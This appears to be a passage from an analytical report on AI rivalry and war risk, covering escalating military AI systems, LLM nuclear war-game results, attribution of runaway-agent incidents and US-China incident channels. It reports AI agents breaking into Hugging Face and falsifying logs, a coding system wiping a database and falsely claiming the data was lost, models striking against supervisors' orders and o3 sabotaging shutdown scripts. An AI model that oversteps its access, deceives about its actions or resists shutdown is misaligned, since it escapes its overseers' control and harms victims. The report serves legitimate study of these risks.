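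But an attacker with more control can be more precise. When the missing examples were restored, the loyalty almost never extended to the wrong politician. The effects of a deceptive input aimed at one sensor for a few minutes are also easier to predict than those of a change to a model that millions of people use. The objection is therefore strongest against poisoning of public data and weakest against an insider or a carefully timed deception.

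Unpredictability also deters only attackers with something to lose from an accident. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and say that fear of exposure and retaliation holds them back. That fear is probably strongest in peacetime. A government that already expects to lose a war may accept a much higher risk that its attack will go wrong.

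## Can AI systems that obey their own side still start a war?

Two rival AI systems may help to start a war even if both are free of sabotage and pursue exactly the goals their owners intended. The danger comes from how their instructions combine, which neither owner can test in advance because each keeps its own instructions secret.

Two programs can each do what their owners told them to do and still produce a result that neither owner wants. In a harmless example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking enormous prices for the same book about flies. The first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software charged about 1.27 times the first's price, probably because the second seller had no copy and would have to buy one. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and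 one reached $23.7 million before anybody stepped in.

### From an ambiguous move to open fire

In a hypothetical case, two hostile navies face each other across a strait. An uncrewed patrol boat loses its radio link and drifts into the other side's waters. That side has instructed its coastal defence system to treat any crossing as a probe, so the system jams the boat and points a targeting radar at it. The boat's owner has told its own system that a targeting radar usually comes before a missile. Within seconds, that system jams the coastal radar and moves nearby warships into firing positions. The coastal system's instructions are to treat anyone who blinds its radar as about to attack, so it fires at the nearest ship.

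Officers on both sides approved each of these responses in advance, and each is defensible on its own. This is inadvertent escalation on both sides. Human crews might have made the same mistakes, but probably more slowly, giving somebody time to ask about the boat. Here, the two governments first hear of the incident after shots have been fired, and each has some evidence that the other started it. Their leaders then face Schelling's problem of whether to wait or strike first.

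How fast such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies and how badly it misreads the other. Let *r* be the strength of a system's reply divided by its estimate of the hostile act it is answering, and let *m* be that estimate divided by the act's actual strength. If *r* and *m* are the same for both sides, each round of one reply per side multiplies the level of hostility by (*rm*)².

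Suppose both systems reply in exact proportion (*r* = 1) but overestimate each other's moves by 10 per cent (*m* = 1.1). Hostility then grows by 21 per cent a round and passes ten times its starting level in the thirteenth round. If a round takes a day, leaders have almost two weeks to notice and intervene. If it takes ten seconds, they have about two minutes. The exchange would die out if both systems replied at 90 per cent of the strength they perceived.

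No government could work out these numbers for a real rival. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that adversaries used to understand each other's ways of fighting and could rehearse against them. Rivals are now unlikely to reveal what their military AI can do, so two such systems will probably first interact in a live crisis.

The ambiguous move could also be fake. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz describe AI-generated audio that spread while India and Pakistan were fighting in May 2025, in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. They argue that such a clip can do harm even if nobody fully believes it, because the uncertainty makes caution look like weakness.

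### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two American market regulators reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. The fund set the program's target rate at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

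In one period of about 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Researchers have since disputed how much the fund was to blame, and American prosecutors argued that fake orders from a trader in London had contributed to the fall.

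The crash shows that programs with different owners can together produce a result that no owner wanted, and that one program can misread another's activity. It also shows that even a very short pause can help, but the exchange could impose that pause on everyone, and no authority can impose one on two armed forces. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's most absurd trades. Losing a ship also gives a country a reason to hit back, whereas falling prices eventually attract buyers, who help stop the fall.

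Other differences make war less likely than a crash. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, and most armed forces still require a person to approve most attacks. An exchange lasting only seconds is plausible mainly in computer networks, radio jamming and air defence, where machines already act at that speed.

### Early crisis simulations

No armed force has published a record of two rival AI systems meeting in a crisis, so researchers have used language models to simulate one. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 turns, and tested five models this way. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly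 and in ways that were hard to predict, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear strikes were rare.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and 214 national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. Nuclear weapons weren't among the options. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

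In the Rivera simulation, each model acted for its own country and had no superior to disobey, so the escalation came from models doing the job they had been given. By contrast, in a later simulation by Xu and colleagues (2025), which Fujimoto and Benz also describe, some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, which would be a loss of control.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

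The most widely reported simulation is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

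On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, which the models could not see. Mentioning nuclear weapons as a possibility scored 125, a tactical strike on a military target 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000.

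Headlines reported that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The figure caused some confusion because it appears twice in Payne's results. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) puts the threats in the headline and quotes Payne on the strikes further down. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports strikes in 20 of 21 games.

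Payne's measure also includes two threats against cities above the threshold of 450, so a player that jumped straight to one of them would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons. Claude reached the threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war was rare, and a model deliberately chose it only once.

The differences between pairs of players matter more than the total for the question of rival systems. Payne compares three games from a scenario in which allies watch to see whether each leader will back down.

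| Players | Highest level reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (threat to destroy major cities) | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland) | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125 (nuclear signalling) | 40 turns |

In this scenario, GPT-5.2 never went beyond a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, so it was Claude that attacked in their game. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen a long, tense peace, with no sign that another opponent could respond to the same restraint with a nuclear strike.

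The models also misread each other. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept its word, and it lost all four such games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply if it was losing as the deadline approached, and it won six of its eight games. On the eleventh turn of one 12-turn game, Claude wrote a private assessment in which it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

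Threats seldom led to de-escalation. Opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use or worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although models sometimes reduced the violence.

### How much the rules explain

Critics say that these results reflect the game as much as the models. Payne's scenarios strongly encouraged escalation. In one, he told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that the winner would take everything after 15 turns. Payne acknowledges that his deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

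The scoring rewarded escalation too. On each turn, the player who chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Threats against cities counted fully only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon in the game. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but the rules had no separate penalty for civilian deaths. GPT-5.2's defeats are weak evidence that restraint fails in real crises, because the rules nearly guaranteed that a restrained player would lose territory to a forceful one.

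Payne also included accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming up to three steps more severe, and only the player who took the action knew that the escalation was unintended. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the totals for each model include these cases. Payne explains them in his text, but a reader who looks only at the totals would think that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war more often than Gemini did.

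Other experts doubt that we can learn much about governments from such games. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* calls the King's results abstract and of limited use for understanding real escalation, and prefers detailed scenarios that draw on exercises with people. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear use, because elected leaders would face public outrage and autocrats are even less willing to share power. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make such decisions.

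Nobody seems to have replicated the tournament, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The differences between pairs are more informative because every pair in the table played under the same rules, although each row is a single game.

The objection about nuclear launch is convincing, but it doesn't cover the incident in the strait. Governments can keep launch decisions entirely in human hands and still delegate jamming, patrols and air defence to AI systems because of the need for speed discussed earlier. The people who control the nuclear weapons would then have to deal with a conflict that those systems had started.

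### AI as an adviser

A language model is more likely to advise an official. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models in that role. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

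In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Nuclear use appeared far more common in Payne's tournament, which also included GPT-5.2, but the two studies measured it differently. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns with two choices each. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 48 per cent of such games would include at least one. A small risk in each piece of advice can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. The tournament's actual rate was about twice that 48 per cent, and its scoring and scenarios could explain some of the difference.

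The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

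Recommendations also depended on the country. Averaged over the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes took these into account. A quarter of the answers they examined for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But rivals who consult the same model might receive quite different advice about the same crisis, and each might wrongly assume that the other had received the same advice.

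The benchmark can't show whether officials would follow the advice. No human experts answered the same questions for comparison, and no opponent responded to the model's choice. Models couldn't recommend a private message to the other side or ask for more information, which a good adviser might do first. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

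Even without making military decisions, AI can also influence officials before a crisis begins, through the exercises they use for planning. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative Washington think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate American nuclear policies, running each scenario 100 times with different assumptions about alliances, leaders and weapons. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that repeated simulations make nuclear war seem more normal. If striking first comes out best in six of ten runs, planners may remember that figure in a real crisis, although it depends on assumptions they would otherwise question. RUSI's article instead suggests that AI could help people think in new ways about escalation and bargaining.

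### What kind of alignment would help?

Better alignment with each owner should prevent some accidental wars. A war neither owner wants may itself seem a failure of alignment, because a system that acted on its owner's wishes would have predicted where the exchange was heading and held back. That is a fair criticism of the crude rules in the strait example, and of the pricing software that charged millions for a book about flies.

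Making AI systems obey their own side can't prevent every war. In Schelling's problem, two governments that understand their situation perfectly can still attack, because each thinks that waiting is more dangerous. An AI system that faithfully served either government would reach the same conclusion and might act on it sooner. Fearon's bargaining problems also remain, since an obedient system would hide its owner's weaknesses and bluff about its owner's strengths.

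Loyalty to one side can even make a misunderstanding worse. Payne's models could have announced that an escalation was accidental, but some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use this reputation to secure its gains. A human adviser might well suggest the same, and a government that wanted to win would have no reason to call the model misaligned.

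Some extra instructions could reduce the risk without the rival's cooperation. Nazir and Imtiaz discuss "default-to-delay", in which strange or uncertain data makes a nuclear command system slow down instead of raising the alarm faster. This would restore some of the time for thought that Petrov used in 1983. But an enemy that knew about the rule could feed the system strange data just before an attack, so the rule better suits a country whose forces can survive a first strike.

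A government could also instruct its system to reply a little less forcefully than the provocation seems to deserve. In the earlier calculation, only one side needs to do this for hostility to shrink. If one system replies at 80 per cent of what it thinks it saw and the other at 100 per cent, hostility falls by about 3 per cent a round, even though both still overestimate each other's moves by 10 per cent. But the restrained side may lose ground each time, and a rival that notices can exploit this. Even in the peaceful game between two copies of GPT-5.2, one side slowly lost territory.

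Alignment would do more to prevent war if both governments gave their systems some of the same aims. For example, they might agree that neither system will jam the other side's nuclear warning radars, and that each will report its own accidents truthfully. Each government would then have to accept that its system will sometimes pass up an advantage. It would also need a reason to believe that the rival's system has the same instructions, because a false report of an accident would be good cover for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz warn that current safety methods can't guarantee that advanced models in military use will take account of how countries react to one another. In the 2010 flash crash, one exchange could stop all its traders at once, but two rival governments would each have to build a pause into their own forces and trust the other to have done the same.

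## How would a government tell a runaway AI from a rival's attack?

A pause in a fast-moving crisis helps only if the two governments use it to find out what happened. Attribution, which means working out who or what caused an incident and whether anybody intended it, was hard even before AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

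AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack a target that no person chose. Even if investigators prove that an agent did the damage, they might not learn who ran it or, if they do, whether that person ordered the attack. An incident could also involve both a runaway AI and a rival, since the rival's laboratory may have lost control of its own agent, or the rival may have corrupted one of the victim's.

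### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 players played senior officials advising an American president in a near-future scenario. They had two hours and no preparation.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but the government can't tell who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

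In all four runs, the players' first-turn advice depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a runaway AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

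Smith and colleagues report that the players considered these replies mutually exclusive. A government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against a common danger. The first reply conflicts with the other two much more than they conflict with each other, since both involve working with China. The players therefore most urgently needed to know whether China was responsible, and could have waited for a more exact answer.

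However, the players were uncomfortable waiting because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action. Schelling described a similar fear, although here the government would also not know who might attack.

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In a crisis, a rival might mistake even these defensive measures for preparations to attack, because a state that expected to start a war would also secure its military communications first.

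For future crises, the players wanted ways to analyse an AI model quickly, trace its owner and distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack. Many pointed out that most of the necessary experts work for AI companies. The players also wanted to deter other states from exploiting the disorder, and to set up a back channel to China before a crisis began.

The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only one of the four groups consisted entirely of current or former officials. RAND also designed the scenario to emphasise loss of control. Above all, the players received the correct attribution as an established fact in the second turn, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe it.

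### When three explanations fit equally well

An example with invented numbers shows how good evidence can leave a government undecided. The government first puts the chance that a rival state is behind an attack at 60 per cent, criminals at 30 per cent and a runaway AI at 10 per cent. Investigators then discover that the attack has also damaged the rival's own networks and that nobody has demanded anything. They would expect both findings in 10 per cent of attacks by a rival, 20 per cent of attacks by criminals and 60 per cent of attacks by a runaway AI. Under Bayes' rule, the government multiplies each starting chance by the matching likelihood. The result is 6 per cent in all three cases, so the three explanations are now equally likely.

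| Explanation | Chance before the evidence | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | one third |
| Criminals | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | one third |
| Runaway AI | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | one third |

The evidence is six times as likely if the cause is a runaway AI than if it is a rival's attack, but the government initially thought a rival's attack was six times as likely as a runaway AI, so the two explanations are now equally likely.

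A rival might also plant such evidence. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their code resemble North Korea's, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. If a rival would plant the evidence in three in ten attacks rather than one in ten, the chance that the rival is responsible rises back to 60 per cent.

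The government's best response depends on these chances and on how much harm each mistake would do. The next table adds invented losses for three possible responses.

| Reply | Loss if the rival did it | Loss if criminals did it | Loss if a runaway AI did it | Average loss before the evidence | Average loss after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the rival | 10 | 90 | 200 | 53 | 100 |
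| Ask the rival for help | 150 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 63 |
| Take only no-regret measures | 70 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 57 |

A government that acts on its first suspicion will mobilise, while one that examines the evidence will take only the no-regret measures. If a government could learn the true cause before choosing, its average loss would fall from 57 to 17. It should therefore wait for a reliable answer as long as waiting adds less than 40 to its loss. But each further attack during the wait adds to the loss, so a correct attribution may come too late to be useful.

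The likelihoods are the weakest part of any such calculation. Governments have decades of experience with intrusions by states and criminals and can estimate roughly how each behaves, but they have very few cases of runaway AI agents to learn from.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the break-in during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

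OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it give the sequence:

- The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.
- Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.
- OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.
- OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August.

Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, slightly longer than the week in RAND's scenario. The victim told the public about the attack four days before the developer knew its agents were involved.

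The victim would have struggled to guess the agents' motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercise would be scored. A company that found hundreds of coordinated intruders altering its logs would have had more reason to suspect criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

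Attribution was easier than it might have been because OpenAI could examine what its own agents had written to one another, and it let outsiders study the case. Both companies are also based in the United States, so nobody needed a foreign government's permission to compare the evidence.

In another incident, this one across a border, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion. Australia and the United States are close allies, which made it easier for Australia to accept that the agent had acted without orders from Washington.

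### The same incidents between America and China

Suppose the July agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead. By 16 July, Chinese investigators might have known that the intruders used American models and were covering their tracks. They would also have known that OpenAI does work for the Pentagon. If Beijing had asked Washington on 17 July about the attack, American officials could have sincerely denied any involvement. Three days later they would have had to correct themselves, and their denial could have looked like a lie that Beijing had exposed.

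A breach of a Chinese health portal would have been confusing in another way, because intelligence services also steal personal records. But a government that mistook it for ordinary espionage might have reacted mildly, since states spy on each other constantly and rarely fight over it. The danger would be much greater if an AI agent disabled a hospital or entered a military network, particularly during a crisis over Taiwan.

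An American government might be just as suspicious if a Chinese company's agent did the damage. The Chinese government has extensive powers over Chinese companies, so its claim to have known nothing might seem implausible even if true. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

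### Warning signs of loss of control

If governments could recognise a runaway AI by its behaviour, they would depend less on a rival's assurances. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a list of warning signs. The method comes from Cold War intelligence analysts, who listed the things an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving forces forward, and then watched for them.

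Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control an *indicator*. An *indication* is documented evidence that it has actually happened. They propose seven indicators:

- *Scheming*: covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
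- *Deception*: systematically creating false beliefs.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond set limits.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a wrong objective that happened to produce good results in training.
- *Drift*: a gradual weakening of alignment while a system is in use.

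They find indications of all seven, although many come from experiments. One real case is the coding system described earlier, which wiped a company's live database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. People caught and contained this failure, but it shows that a system can obstruct an investigation without being especially powerful.

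The proposal also has six warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any indications. At level 1, they appear only in research and controlled evaluations, and at level 2, isolated incidents occur in systems that people use. At level 3, consistent patterns appear across different uses. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and the harm is large. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies today.

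The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened five months after the scheme was published, doesn't fit neatly into one level. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests level 1. But they broke into a real company, coordinated with one another and concealed what they were doing, which are signs of level 4. Officials in two countries could apply the same scheme to this incident and reach very different conclusions.

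Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three larger weaknesses. Control might fail in an unforeseen way that produces none of the listed signs. By the time an incident reaches level 4, the system may already be in wide use. AI systems can also cause harm before people have time to respond to a warning.

An indicator is evidence of a runaway AI only if it is more common in runaways than in deliberate attacks. Concealment and unauthorised access are poor evidence because human intruders use both. Scheming against the developer and resisting shutdown are more distinctive, but the victim probably won't see them. The developer might, so the country under suspicion is likely to hold the best evidence.

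### What America and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. The agreement covered how each state would make its own decisions, but it gave neither side a way to explain an accident to the other.

The US and China began talks about AI incidents in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry then said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

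After Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House referred to "super intelligence" incidents, using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both sides treat the terms as synonyms, but if one later took "super intelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, it could argue that the agreement didn't cover an ordinary agent's mistake.

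The channel still seemed to be a plan almost seven weeks later. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent described it as one in a speech on 10 November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The reported agreement goes well beyond the 2024 promise, but the evidence for it is thinner. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

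The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz points out that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. The Centrum.cz article also raises the question of whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, an officer could approve a campaign and leave thousands of later decisions to machines without breaking the promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

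News from December suggests little progress since. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article drawing on the South China Morning Post, describes the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

Military contacts have been more regular. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries are working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreement within the American administration has slowed it. In early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet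 again within days.

### Which incidents to report, and to whom

Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

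A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce many reports, each of which might reveal a weakness to a rival. With a high threshold, governments would report nothing until an incident had already caused serious harm, when a frightened government would be least inclined to accept an innocent explanation. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has urged the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report.

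Each government would also have to hear about incidents from its own companies first, and Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. Such rules would help only once a company knew what its system had done. In July, OpenAI would have had nothing to report for a week after the attack ended.

Public statements don't specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. So far, economic officials have led the AI talks, while defence officials have discussed crisis communications separately. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A warning that went first to a trade official might not reach them quickly.

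In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase.

A runaway AI could also interfere with the channel. Players in one of the RAND exercises argued that agents as widespread as those in the second turn would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A hotline for such an incident would need equipment separate from the networks the agents could reach.

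### Why would a rival believe the warning?

Suppose the three explanations in the earlier example are still equally likely when the rival announces that one of its agents escaped and caused the damage. The rival would have no reason to say this if criminals were responsible, so the statement rules them out. But a government that had ordered the attack might be just as likely to say it as one that had really lost control of an agent. In that case, the chance of a deliberate attack rises from one third to a half, even if the rival is telling the truth.

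Evidence that is hard to fake would help much more. If an honest rival could always supply convincing records of the escape, and a guilty one could forge them only one time in ten, seeing them would lower the estimated chance of a deliberate attack to about 9 per cent. Given the losses in the earlier table, the government should take only no-regret measures after a bare statement, but ask for the rival's help after seeing the records.

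The records would probably show how the agent worked, how it escaped and which defences failed. A government might not want a rival to learn any of this, even to prove its innocence. Fearon's weak state has much the same difficulty in proving its strength. Triolo told VOA that the channel could be useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

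A warning is also more convincing if it comes early enough to help the other side defend itself, because an attacker would spoil its own plan by telling the victim which systems the agents were about to enter. The developer can give such a warning only if it notices the escape almost at once. In July 2026 OpenAI identified its agents seven days after they had finished, too late for a warning to protect anyone.

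Governments could build some trust beforehand by reporting small incidents that the other side would never have discovered. A government gains little from lying about such incidents, and the other side can check some of the reports against its own records. VOA's experts hoped for a modest version of this in November, an exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices. A record of honest reports would still be weaker evidence in a major crisis, because a state might tell the truth about small accidents for years so that one later lie would be believed.

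## Why does rivalry make it costlier to switch an AI system off?

A government that discovers a dangerous fault in one of its AI systems will switch it off only if it is both technically able and willing to. The misalignment argument is mostly about ability. Bostrom argues that a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown, and Carlsmith that it might copy itself onto computers its operators don't know about. Rivalry mainly affects willingness, because a government may fear what a rival will do while the system is off.

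Existing models sometimes obstruct shutdown in tests. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script that would have shut it down, and it did so in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The situations were contrived, and a model that edits a script can't stop somebody from cutting the power. If a system runs only on machines its owner controls, being willing to switch it off is probably still harder than being able to.

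### When is shutdown worth it?

In an example with invented numbers, a government loses 1,000 if it leaves a runaway system on, and 20 if it shuts a system down, whether or not the system was dangerous. Shutdown is the better choice if the chance of loss of control is above 2 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that a rival exploits the shutdown, causing a further loss of 400, the expected loss from shutdown rises by 120, to 140, and the threshold rises to 14 per cent. A government that put the chance of loss of control at 10 per cent would switch the system off if it had no rival, but leave it on if it had one.

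If both sides shut down together and can verify it, the chance that the rival exploits the gap might fall from 30 to 5 per cent. Shutdown then costs 40 and pays above 4 per cent. In general, it pays when

*p* > (*S* + *qR*) / *C*,

where *p* is the chance of loss of control, *C* the cost of leaving a runaway system on, *S* the direct cost of shutdown, *q* the chance that a rival takes advantage and *R* the damage if it does.

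The threshold also depends on the government's ability to shut the system down. If the government thinks a shutdown would work only half the time, it gives up just as much for half the expected benefit, so the threshold when there is a rival doubles to 28 per cent.

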